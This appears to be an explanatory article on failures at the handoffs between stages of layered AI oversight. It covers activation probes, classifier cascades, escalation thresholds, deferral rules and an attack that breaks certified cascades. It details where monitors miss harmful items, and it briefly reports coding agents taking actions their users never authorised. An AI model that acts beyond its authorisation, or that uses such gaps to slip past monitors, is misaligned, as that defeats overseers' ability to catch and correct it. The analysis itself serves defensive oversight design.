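# Failures at the handoffs between stages of layered AI oversight

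## How layered oversight works and what a handoff failure is

Layered oversight is the practice of watching an AI model with several monitors instead of one. Developers of large language models use it to find the few harmful items in a very large flow of harmless ones, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an automated agent's attempt to delete a database that its user never mentioned. In a typical arrangement, a detector that uses little compute screens everything, a stronger model that uses more compute examines what the detector flags, and people review what remains. Each monitor is a *stage* of the pipeline, whether it is a fixed rule, a small statistical classifier, a language model or a person. A *handoff* is the point where one stage either passes an item, a score, a verdict or a responsibility to the next stage or withholds it.

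A *handoff failure* occurs when a pipeline misses a harmful item that a later stage would have caught if it had received the item, its context and the intended meaning of the earlier stage's verdict. Developers usually report how accurate a monitor is on its own, as Yang points out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), but accuracy figures for single stages cannot reveal these failures.

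### One exchange, three stages

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a program that would get into another company's payroll system, and presents the request as a security audit. As the model reads the request, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal representation of the text. The first stage of oversight is an activation probe, a small classifier that developers train on the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the payroll request scores 0.6 and the developer has set the probe to flag anything above 0.5, the pipeline sends the exchange to the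 next stage.

The second stage is a language-model classifier. It receives the text of the exchange with written instructions on what counts as harmful, and software reads its answer as a verdict. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such a classifier to handle inputs unlike the training data better than a probe does. If the classifier finds the request harmful, or cannot decide, the exchange joins a queue for a human reviewer, who reads it with whatever context the queue displays and then acts on the account or releases the exchange. At the first handoff, the classifier gets the text without the activations, and at the second, the reviewer may get a label without the reasons for it.

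Oversight pipelines are layered because running the strongest monitor on everything is expensive. Running a second model of comparable ability over every exchange could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár and colleagues, whereas a probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. Their combination of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar gain from pairing probes with all but the most expensive language model in its comparison.

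Layered oversight also saves money when the first stage is not a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages cost about 43% of what it would have cost to run the second stage on all traffic. In *StepShield* (2026), which covers the monitoring of autonomous agents, free text-matching rules settle 74.2% of an agent's steps and a model judge checks the rest at $0.0003 a step. A million steps therefore cost about $77, compared with $300 if the judge checked them all. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive than any of these stages, so *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of each human review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly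 wage, and weighs it against the cost of an unnoticed error.

### Scores, thresholds and what they measure

A stage flags any item that scores above its *threshold*. For example, a stage might review 10,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful, and flag 18 of the harmful ones and 100 harmless ones. Its *recall*, the share of harmful items that it catches, is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and its miss rate is the other 10%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 100 out of 9,980, or about 1%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 18 out of 118, or about 15%. The last two figures reflect the same 100 mistakes. When harm is rare, a stage that flags few of the harmless items can still fill the next stage's queue mostly with false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises recall but lengthens the queue. *End-to-end recall* is the share of harmful items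 that the whole pipeline catches.

*Calibration* is the match between a stage's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a probe is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the exchanges that it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A badly calibrated probe can still have excellent recall at a well-chosen threshold, since a single threshold depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration begins to matter when the pipeline uses the score to decide which stage should judge the case, which is the job of a *deferral rule*. Kramár and colleagues use a rule with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, applied to the probe's score *s*:

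- if *s* ≤ τ₁, the exchange counts as harmless;
- if τ₁ < *s* < τ₂, the language model decides;
- if *s* ≥ τ₂, the exchange counts as harmful.

The range between the two thresholds is the *escalation band*. A harmful item that scores below τ₁ is a *confident miss*. The probe is wrong about the item, but the rule treats the low score as confident and does not escalate it.

### Cascades and stacks

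Developers and critics both speak of "layers", but the word covers two arrangements that fail in opposite ways. In an *escalation cascade*, a later stage receives only what an earlier stage flags. The pipeline catches a harmful item only if every stage flags it, and a harmless item causes a false alarm only if every stage flags it too. In a *blocking stack*, each layer checks every item and can stop it alone. Harm gets through only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can raise a false alarm. Yang describes the gates that check an agent's actions before they run as working this way. Adding a stage to a cascade therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses, while adding a layer to a stack reduces misses but increases false alarms.

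A second stage that reduces false alarms can also let through many more of the actions that should be blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs commands on a user's computer, and its "auto mode" replaces the user's approval of each command with a two-stage classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage, a quick yes-or-no filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions when it works alone. Adding the second stage, which reasons about whatever the first has flagged, lowers this figure to 0.4%. It also raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions in which the assistant had gone beyond what its user authorised.

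Many real systems mix the two forms. Under the two-threshold rule above, the probe can block an item on its own when its score is high enough, as a layer in a stack would. It can also clear an item with a low enough score without the language model ever seeing it, so the low end of the range is the one that matters for misses.

The two arrangements also have separate histories. The cascade comes from computer vision. Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) used one to find faces in photographs. A typical image contains some 50,000 places to look and at most a few dozen faces, so their detector ran 38 classifiers in order of increasing complexity and discarded a patch as soon as any classifier rejected it. On a difficult test set, it computed about ten features per patch, out of more than 6,000 available. Since no later stage could recover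 a rejected face, they lowered the first stage's threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, and accepted that it would also pass 40% of everything else. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, states the general principle that each stage should aim for extremely high detection with modest false positives, rather than low overall error. Cunningham and colleagues followed much the same principle 25 years later when they set their first threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, although attackers, unlike photographs, can change in response to the detector.

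Layered oversight descends from defence in depth, a military idea that nuclear engineers adopted. *Defense in Depth*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea from the trench systems of the First World War to the "lines of defense" around the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, and dates the term's first use in nuclear safety to 1958. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defence in depth requires each level to be effective independently of the others. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known image. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving, so an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

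The Swiss cheese model fits AI oversight less well than its popularity suggests. It depicts a stack in which the holes in every slice must line up for an accident to happen, but in a cascade a single hole in the first slice is enough. As Perneger (2005) observes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the model also emphasises randomness over deliberate action, while some of the people AI monitors watch for are deliberately looking for holes. Reason's less famous distinction between active failures and latent conditions applies better. Active failures are slips by people in direct contact with the system, while latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers build in and that may lie dormant for years. A badly placed escalation band is a latent condition, the kind of weakness that Reason argued people can find and repair before an accident.

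### Three gaps

A *threshold gap* opens when a stage never passes the item on. For example, a harmful prompt scores 0.30, the escalation band begins at 0.35, and the stronger model never runs. This example is based on GuardChain, a three-stage filter in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which passes a prompt on only when its score lies within 0.15 of the decision boundary, assumed here to be 0.5. Narrower bands meant fewer calls to the resource-intensive last stage but more misses. The same paper reports that two of the classifiers it compared fail on different inputs, with no overlap. A threshold gap does the most damage in this situation, because the model that would have recognised the prompt never receives it. Widening the band does not always help. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, sending more traffic to the language model beyond a certain point increased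 the error rate, because the model also overrode the probe where the probe was right.

A *meaning gap* occurs when the item or its verdict arrives but is taken to mean something different at the next stage than it meant at the previous one. For example, a judge returns "review", meaning that a person should look, but the receiving software has rules only for "block" and "allow", so it runs the action. Yang's gates return one of four verdicts (allow, warn, block or review), and he had to score his whole experiment twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a failure to stop the action. Even a plain flag is ambiguous. The first filter in Claude Code is instructed to err towards blocking, so its "yes" amounts to a request for a closer look, and a reviewer could misread it as a considered finding of harm.

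A *deferral gap* arises when a case goes to a stage that cannot handle it, or to nobody. For example, an agent working overnight might ask for human approval when no one is on duty. Yang notes that a judge that escalates cases contributes nothing if there is no human to receive them, however cautious its verdicts look in a table of results. Claude Code's auto mode hands over to the user after three consecutive denials or twenty in total, and if no user is present, it terminates the process. This closes the gap but leaves the work unfinished. The gap remains when a question about pathogens goes to a reviewer who doesn't know biology, even though the case has reached a person.

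### The later-stage test

To distinguish a handoff failure from an ordinary one, a reviewer can take a harmful item that the pipeline missed and run the later stage on it, with the full context and an explanation of what the earlier verdict was meant to convey. If the later stage catches the item, the handoff failed. If every stage misses it, the stages themselves failed, and a better rule for passing cases on would not have helped.

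If the later stage received the missed item and cleared it, the test compares its answer in the pipeline with its answer under full information, and only a change of answer points to the handoff. By this standard, most of the extra misses in Claude Code's second stage look like stage failures. Both stages see the same input apart from the final instruction, so little can get lost between them, and the second stage judges some dangerous actions to be authorised. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so a single catch on a second attempt may be luck. If the missing stage is a person, someone has to decide which person the pipeline was supposed to provide, and how much time that person would have had.

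Without such a test, the claim that failures cluster at the boundaries between stages is nearly empty. Whenever the first stage of a cascade misses an item, it also fails to pass it on, so one observer can blame a weak probe and another a bad handoff for the same miss. With the test, a developer can count the handoff failures. Suppose a probe clears 100 harmful items and the classifier behind it, run on all of them, flags 70. Those 70 are handoff failures, and lowering the probe's threshold might catch many of them. If the classifier flags only 10, the two stages have *correlated misses*, meaning that they miss the same items more often than chance would produce, and the developer needs a different kind of detector. Any cascade that saves money by withholding items from its best stage should be expected to have some handoff failures. The claim is that they make up a large share of the harmful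 items that get through.

Obtaining the number is awkward because it requires running the more resource-intensive stage on items that the earlier stage cleared, which a cascade is designed to avoid. Sampling is of limited help when harmful items are rare. In the example of 10,000 exchanges, the earlier stage left 9,882 unflagged, two of which were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about 0.2 harmful items on average.

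## What the mathematics says about thresholds and deferral rules

Since a cascade catches a harmful item only if every stage flags it, the end-to-end recall of two stages is a product of two probabilities, both of which concern harmful items only:

end-to-end recall = P(stage 1 flags) × P(stage 2 flags, given that stage 1 did)

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the pipeline's recall cannot exceed that of stage 1. If stage 1 catches 95% of harmful items, the whole pipeline catches at most 95%, even if the second stage and the reviewers make no mistakes.

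In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), Viola and Jones gave formulas for the accuracy of their face detector, a cascade of stages. The cascade's detection rate is the product of its stages' detection rates, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces keep about 90% of them, and if each stage also passes 30% of non-faces, only about six non-faces in a million pass all ten. The formulas hold only if each stage's rates describe the examples that reach it. Non-faces that pass the first stage look more like faces than most non-faces do, so later stages produce more false positives on them than a test on ordinary images would suggest. A developer who tests each stage separately on ordinary images and multiplies the results will therefore underestimate the cascade's false-positive rate.

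### A million exchanges

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Stage 1 has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Stage 2 has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on the exchanges it receives. People can read 300 of the exchanges that stage 2 flags, chosen at random.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
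| Stage 1 escalates | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Stage 2 sends to people | 85.5 | 500 | about 585 |
| People read | about 44 | about 256 | 300 |

The two automated stages together have a recall of 85.5%. If reviewers recognise every harmful exchange they read, the whole pipeline has a recall of about 44%. Of the 56 harmful exchanges it misses, stage 1 misses 5, stage 2 misses 9 or 10, and about 42 are left unread in the queue. Both stages flagged those 42 correctly and a reviewer would have caught them, so they are handoff failures by the later-stage test. Reviewers would catch more harm by reading the highest-scoring exchanges first than by reading a random sample, provided stage 2 tends to score real harm above its false alarms.

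### When misses overlap

The second factor in the product depends on how often the two stages miss the same items. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, and *b* is the share that both miss. A cascade misses every item that either detector misses, which is 20% − *b* of harmful items, while a blocking stack misses only the share *b*.

| How the misses fall | Both miss (*b*) | Cascade misses | Stack misses |
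|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same items | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Half of them coincide | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| All of them coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two miss rates always add up to 20%, so any overlap that harms the stack helps the cascade by the same amount. The usual advice to combine detectors that are as different as possible is therefore sound for a stack but can be wrong for a cascade. This comparison holds each detector's own miss rate fixed, so a second stage that is both different and much more accurate may still be the better choice.

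Medical statisticians have long worked with the same arithmetic, because doctors often order a second test only after a positive first one. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on diagnosing an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the recall of two tests in series as the product of their separate recalls plus a covariance term, which measures how much the tests succeed and fail together. For tests in parallel, where either positive result is enough, the same term is subtracted from recall. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the tests tend to agree, the second has higher recall among people who tested positive on the first and lower recall among those who tested negative.

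The people who tested negative correspond to the items that stage 1 of a cascade clears and so never passes to stage 2. If the two detectors each miss 10% of harmful items and their misses are independent, stage 2 would have caught 90% of the harmful items that stage 1 cleared, so those are handoff failures. If the detectors miss exactly the same items, there are no handoff failures. A developer who picks a second stage because it misses different items from the first should therefore expect more handoff failures.

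For harmless items the preference reverses, because a cascade benefits when its stages raise false alarms on different items. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe both effects in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. The ideal pair of stages would flag the same harmful items and different harmless ones, but such a pair may not exist. Fanshawe and colleagues also cite work showing that adding a test to a sequence can make it perform worse.

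Most published calculations assume that test results are independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers do so because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report how their tests depend on one another. The paper gives COVID-19 tests as a counterexample. A PCR test detects the virus early on, while antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is likely to be negative. A clinic that required positive results on both PCR and antibody tests would miss many infections that one test alone could find. Accuracy figures for single AI monitors also leave out how the monitors depend on one another.

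### Setting thresholds together

If a different team tunes each stage, each team will try to improve its own stage's figures. The next table shows how this can affect the review of the million exchanges when people can still read only 300. The alternative recall and false-positive rates are invented, but each changes in the direction that a threshold change would cause.

| Change | Stage 1 recall / false positives | Stage 2 recall / false positives | Stage 2 runs | Queue for people | Harmful exchanges found |
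|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 5% | 90% / 1% | 50,090 | 585 | 44 |
| Lower stage 1 threshold | 99% / 20% | 90% / 1% | 200,079 | 2,089 | 13 |
| Higher stage 1 threshold | 85% / 1% | 90% / 1% | 10,084 | 176 | 76 or 77 |
| Higher stage 2 threshold | 95% / 5% | 80% / 0.4% | 50,090 | 276 | 76 |

A team that answers only for stage 1 would choose the lower threshold, because it raises stage 1's recall from 95% to 99%. But the pipeline would find less than a third as many harmful exchanges as before, because false alarms would overwhelm the reviewers. Raising either threshold makes one stage look worse but greatly improves the pipeline's results.

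The table overstates the benefit of raising the stage 1 threshold. It assumes that stage 2 still flags only 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives, although these are now the most suspicious-looking ones. In the worst case, the stricter first stage would still pass on all 500 of the harmless exchanges that stage 2 originally flagged, and people would find about 40 harmful exchanges, slightly fewer than at the start. Whether the change helps therefore depends on how much the two stages' false alarms overlap, which neither stage's own figures show.

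*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the same problem in document search. A small language model judges a document first from short extracts and then, if needed, from the full text. Each of these steps settles the document if the model's confidence reaches that step's threshold, and a large model decides whatever is left. In the paper's example, the three steps cost 1, 3 and 20 units, and the small model's confidence is 0.85 at the first step and 0.90 at the second. With thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85, the document stops at the first step and costs 1 unit. Raising the first threshold to 0.90 sends it to the second step, for a total of 4 units. Raising the second threshold to 0.95 as well sends it to the large model, for a total of 24. The second threshold affects only documents that the first step passes on, so the best value for either threshold depends on the other. He and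 colleagues therefore test pairs of thresholds against an error limit for the whole cascade and choose the least costly pair that passes.

They also prove that passing more cases on from the first step can increase the total error, as Kramár and colleagues found in their experiments. Passing more cases on from the second step never increases it, but only because *CascadeFilter* counts the large model's answer as correct. The guarantee therefore concerns agreement with that model, and a safety team that tuned a cascade this way would reproduce the final stage's mistakes.

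Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a condition that the best joint setting of the thresholds must satisfy. The accuracy that the pipeline would gain by passing on the cases exactly at a threshold, divided by the cost of passing them on, must be the same at every handoff. If a dollar spent at the first handoff corrected three errors and a dollar spent at the second corrected one, the developer could move a dollar from the second to the first and correct two more errors without spending more. In Bouchard's experiments on five question-answering benchmarks, a search that followed this condition came within 0.12 percentage points of the test accuracy of an exhaustive search.

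In 2004 Viola and Jones called finding the joint optimum "a tremendously difficult problem". They wanted to choose the number of stages and the size of each one as well as the thresholds. They settled for setting minimum rates for each stage, but checked those rates by running the whole cascade built so far. The problem is now manageable for a few fixed language models. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) fit a statistical model of how each stage's confidence depends on that of the stage before it, which lets an optimiser adjust all the thresholds at once.

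### Chow's rule

A threshold can also be derived from the penalties for answering wrongly and for declining to answer. C. Chow published the oldest result of this kind in its standard form in 1970, for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a penalty of *c*, below 0.5, for declining. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − *c* or less.

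With two possible answers, Chow's rule produces an escalation band. If an exchange is harmful with probability *p*, calling it harmless has an expected loss of *p*, calling it harmful has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and passing it on has a loss of *c*. Passing it on is therefore the best choice when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. GuardChain's band runs from 0.35 to 0.65 if its boundary is 0.5. This band would follow Chow's rule if GuardChain's scores were true probabilities and each escalation were 35% as bad as an error, which is a high figure for one more run of a model.

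The symmetric band also depends on a miss and a false alarm being equally bad. If a miss carries a loss of *m* and a false alarm a loss of *f*, the same reasoning gives a band from *c*/*m* to 1 − *c*/*f*. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and an escalation is a fifth as bad as one false alarm. The band then runs from 0.002 to 0.8. A score of 0.1 is well inside this band, but it would probably fall below a symmetric one and be treated as safe. A developer who centres the band on the decision boundary therefore sets its lower edge too high, which makes confident misses more likely.

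Kramár and colleagues tried both designs for their combination of a probe and a language model. They call the symmetric band simple but suboptimal, and prefer to search over both edges together. Their search minimises a weighted error in which a given false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the same miss rate on a set of attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and harmful requests are very rare, a single miss can still count for far more than a single false alarm.

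Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The probabilities need not be exact, though, because, as Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, the rule uses only which side of *c* and 1 − *c* each one falls on. If *c* is 0.2, a monitor that reports 0.88 when the true probability is 0.96 still makes the right decision, because both values are above 0.8. A monitor can therefore be badly calibrated over most of its range without harm, as long as it is accurate near the two thresholds.

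The other assumption is that declining always costs the same, as it would if whoever received the case always got it right.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

In a real pipeline the next stage makes mistakes too. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out the best rule for two fixed models when the second costs *c* to run. A case should go to the second model if

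P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > *c*

Most cascades use only the first model's confidence and send an exchange to the second model when that confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose the first model is 60% likely to be right about exchange A and the second is 65% likely. For exchange B, the figures are 80% and 99%. Any confidence threshold that sends B to the second model also sends A, although the second model adds 19 percentage points on B and only 5 on A. If *c* is 0.1, the best rule sends only B, because the gain on A is smaller than *c*.

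Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring by the first model's confidence achieves the best possible accuracy for any given share of cases passed on, provided that confidence ranks cases in the same order as the difference in reliability between the two models. The simplest example is a second model that is equally reliable on every case. If that model is also perfect, the result reduces to Chow's rule. They then use image classifiers to show three situations in which the two rankings differ.

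Deferring on the first model's confidence alone can work badly when the second model is a specialist. In one experiment, the first model recognised all the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, while the second was trained on all of the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, the first model's confidence worked about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidence. When it was 4% or 2%, the confidence rule kept sending the second model pictures of other things, which it could not identify, and the comparison rule did clearly better by sending mainly dogs. A biology classifier behind a general-purpose probe is in a similar position, because the probe's uncertain cases will include fraud and harassment, which the classifier cannot judge.

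When language models act as judges, the benefit of deferring also depends on what the next stage can add. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the strongest judge in a cascade goes first and passes its least confident verdicts to the next stage. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when it passed on the least confident 20–30% of its verdicts. For a fourth type, passing on verdicts made the results worse at every share tested.

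Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of another collection, CIFAR-100. Neither model could do better than chance on those categories, but the first model had low confidence on them, so the confidence rule passed them to the second. The counterpart in oversight is a policy so vague that trained annotators disagree about what breaks it. Cases under such a policy get low confidence at the first stage and take up reviewers' time that could have gone to cases with an answer.

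The third situation, distribution shift, arises when the mix of cases a model is used on differs from the mix it was trained on. Both models were trained on 500 images for each common category and 50 for each rare one, then tested on equal numbers from each category. The larger model was more accurate on the rare categories, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor indicator of which images belonged to them. This is probably the most serious of the three situations for safety monitoring. A new form of misuse is rare in the training data almost by definition, so a monitor is likely to miss it with high confidence.

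### Training the deferral rule separately

The best deferral rule depends on how likely the second model is to be right, but running that model on every case would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the difference in correctness between the two models. They run both models on labelled examples and mark each +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. The network learns to predict this mark from the first model's outputs alone. In use, the cascade sends the cases with the highest predictions to the second model.

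These trained rules beat plain confidence in all three situations, and they learned to give up on the noisy categories. The rules added little where both models were reliable throughout. The network can also overfit, even though it is tiny. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage became harder to predict, and one trained rule did well on its training examples but not on new ones. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, view these experiments less favourably and see little improvement over plain confidence.

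The method is also harder to apply in AI oversight because a typical safety probe outputs only one number. An ImageNet classifier outputs a probability for each of a thousand categories, which gives the network much more to learn from. A rule that uses only the probe's score must treat exchanges with the same score alike, so it cannot distinguish a harmful exchange that the probe gives a very low score from the thousands of harmless exchanges that score equally low. Training a deferral rule for such a probe would require another source of information, as well as labelled examples of harm on which the developer has run both stages.

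Warren and Dras add two such sources. Their rule uses the small model's internal layers as well as its final answer. It also uses a separate model, less than 1% of the small model's size, to estimate from the question alone how likely the large model is to answer correctly. They tested the rule on multiple-choice questions with two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it matched the accuracy of a rule based on ordinary confidence while sending 15% of questions to the large model instead of 40%, and it reduced total computation by 42.5%. The smallest reduction was 5.8%, on a set of common-sense questions.

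BoolQ is the closest of these tests to a monitor's yes-or-no decision, and estimating the large model's confidence did not help there. A version that used only the small model's internal layers did slightly better over the full range of deferral rates than versions that added either the estimate or the large model's actual confidence. The saving on BoolQ therefore seems to come from using more information from the small first-stage model, which a developer who already runs activation probes is well placed to collect.

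Bouchard explains why a better confidence score does not always make a better deferral rule. AUROC, a common measure of confidence scores, is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. The advantage of escalating by score rather than at random depends on how much better the score predicts the current model's correctness than the later answer's. A score that mainly reflects how hard a question is for every model predicts both, so using it escalates many questions that the later models also get wrong.

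Bouchard tested this with simulated scores whose AUROC for the current model was fixed at 0.9. As the scores came to reflect shared difficulty, their average advantage over random escalation fell from 4.5 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a set of mathematics problems it fell from 3.9 to −1.1, so the scores did worse than random escalation. With real scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, but allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the others. Adding an automated stage therefore needs a better justification than simply having more stages, although question-answering benchmarks do not measure the value of a human reviewer who knows things that the models do not.

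### Losses for deciding stage by stage

Researchers have recently studied whether training can find the best deferral rule. A program cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, because the count jumps or stays flat as the model's settings change. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the real error and cost to theirs. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops surrogates for a model that can hand a case to one of several fixed experts, whether the deferral rule is trained together with the model or afterwards.

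A cascade is harder to analyse because the value of passing a case on at stage 1 depends on what stages 2 and 3 will do with it. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, prove consistency for a loss that trains every classifier and every stage's deferral rule together. Their proof starts at the last decision and works backwards. They argue that separate training wastes data, since each classifier learns from the full range of inputs even though the cascade will send it only some of them. In the running example, stage 2 would learn from a million exchanges but judge only the 50,090 that stage 1 found suspicious. Viola and Jones had avoided part of this problem by training each new stage on the false alarms of the stages before it.

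The proof assumes that a later stage has all the relevant information that earlier stages had. This fails if, for instance, stage 1 sees an account's history and stage 2 sees only a single message. The loss also counts every wrong answer equally, so a safety team would have to adapt it to weight misses more heavily than false alarms. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) shows one way to balance errors, running costs and abstentions. Every model in its cascade can answer, defer or abstain, and a single loss that combines all three quantities determines all the thresholds. Both approaches optimise an average over a fixed distribution of cases, so their results no longer hold once an attacker chooses the inputs.

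## Why stages that are each robust can form a cascade that is not

Because an attacker can alter individual inputs, researchers who study classifiers under attack want a guarantee about each input separately. This guarantee, called a robustness certificate, is a proof that no small change to a given input would alter the classifier's answer. Even if every classifier in a cascade has a valid certificate for an input, those certificates do not, in general, apply to the cascade as a whole.

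### What a certificate guarantees

A classifier *F* is locally robust at an input *x* if *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.1. Since nobody can test every such image, a program called a certifier calculates how far the classifier's scores could move and issues a certificate if no other label could score highest.

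A certifier is sound if it certifies only inputs where the classifier is locally robust. It may still fail to certify some inputs where the classifier is robust. A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct, because a classifier can be robustly wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answers are both correct and certified.

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained image classifiers to earn as many certificates as possible. This training restricted the networks so much that many of their weights became zero. To make up for the lost capacity, the researchers built a cascade, training each new network only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade uses the first answer that comes with a certificate. If there is none, it uses the last network's answer without one.

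The cascade seemed to work well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. With ε set to 2/255, the share of test images without a correct, certified answer fell from 46.1% to 36.4%, though the ordinary error rate rose from 31.7% to 35.9%.

### Two models and two nearby inputs

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that the certificate of such a cascade is unsound, even if every model in it has a sound certifier. The proof needs only two models and two inputs, and an invented example with simple numbers can illustrate it.

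Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, the possible labels are "3" and "8", and ε is 0.1. Model A labels inputs below 0.50 as "3" and inputs above it as "8", while model B does the same with a boundary at 0.70. Each model's certifier certifies an input when it is more than 0.1 from that model's boundary, so both certifiers are sound. The cascade runs model A first.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
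|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 8, no certificate | 3, certificate | 3, certificate |
| 0.62 | 8, certificate | 3, no certificate | 8, certificate |

The two inputs are 0.04 apart, and neither model changes its answer between them. Each model's certificates are all true, but the cascade's answer changes because a different model supplies it. This cascade issues a certificate for every input except 0.60, although its answer switches from 3 to 8 at that point. A sound certifier would have to withhold certificates on both sides of the switch.

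If the correct answer is 3, moving the input from 0.58 to 0.62 produces a handoff failure. Model A settles the case wrongly, and model B, which would have been right, never runs. If the correct answer is 8, moving the input from 0.62 to 0.58 produces a deferral gap. Model A is right about both inputs but has no certificate at 0.58, so the case goes to model B, which is wrong.

### The results on images

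Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published. One cascade of six networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was claimed to give correct and certified answers for 96.33% of test images. For 88.71% of those images, the attack found a version within the permitted distance that the cascade mislabelled. The first network alone had a certified accuracy of 95.54%, and no attack within that distance could have pushed it lower. Adding the other five networks therefore raised the claimed certified accuracy by less than one percentage point, but reduced accuracy under attack from at least 95.54% to 11.17%.

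These figures also show that the first network had already certified nearly all the images on which the attack succeeded. It still labelled the altered versions correctly, as its certificates guaranteed, but it could not certify them. The cascade therefore passed them to later networks, which Wong and colleagues had trained only on images that earlier networks could not certify.

The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on about 3–18% of the images with correct, certified answers. The permitted changes were also smaller. In the tests that limited the change to each pixel, the limit was about 3% or less of the brightness range on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% or 30% on MNIST.

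Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade under attack is "almost always" less accurate than the certified accuracy of its best single network. This holds in 7 of the 15 settings in their table, all on MNIST. In all seven CIFAR-10 settings, the cascade stayed above its best network's certified accuracy. But the comparison is biased toward the cascade, because a stronger attack might lower the cascade's accuracy, whereas the single network's certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum.

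### Restoring the guarantee

Mangal and colleagues propose replacing the cascade with a vote. Every model votes for a label, and the ensemble issues a certificate only if the winning label's certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. This rule is sound because only uncertified models can change their votes when the input changes slightly, and the winning label would keep its lead even if they all switched to the same rival. In the example above, the input 0.58 has one certified vote for 3 and one uncertified vote, so the ensemble correctly does not issue a certificate.

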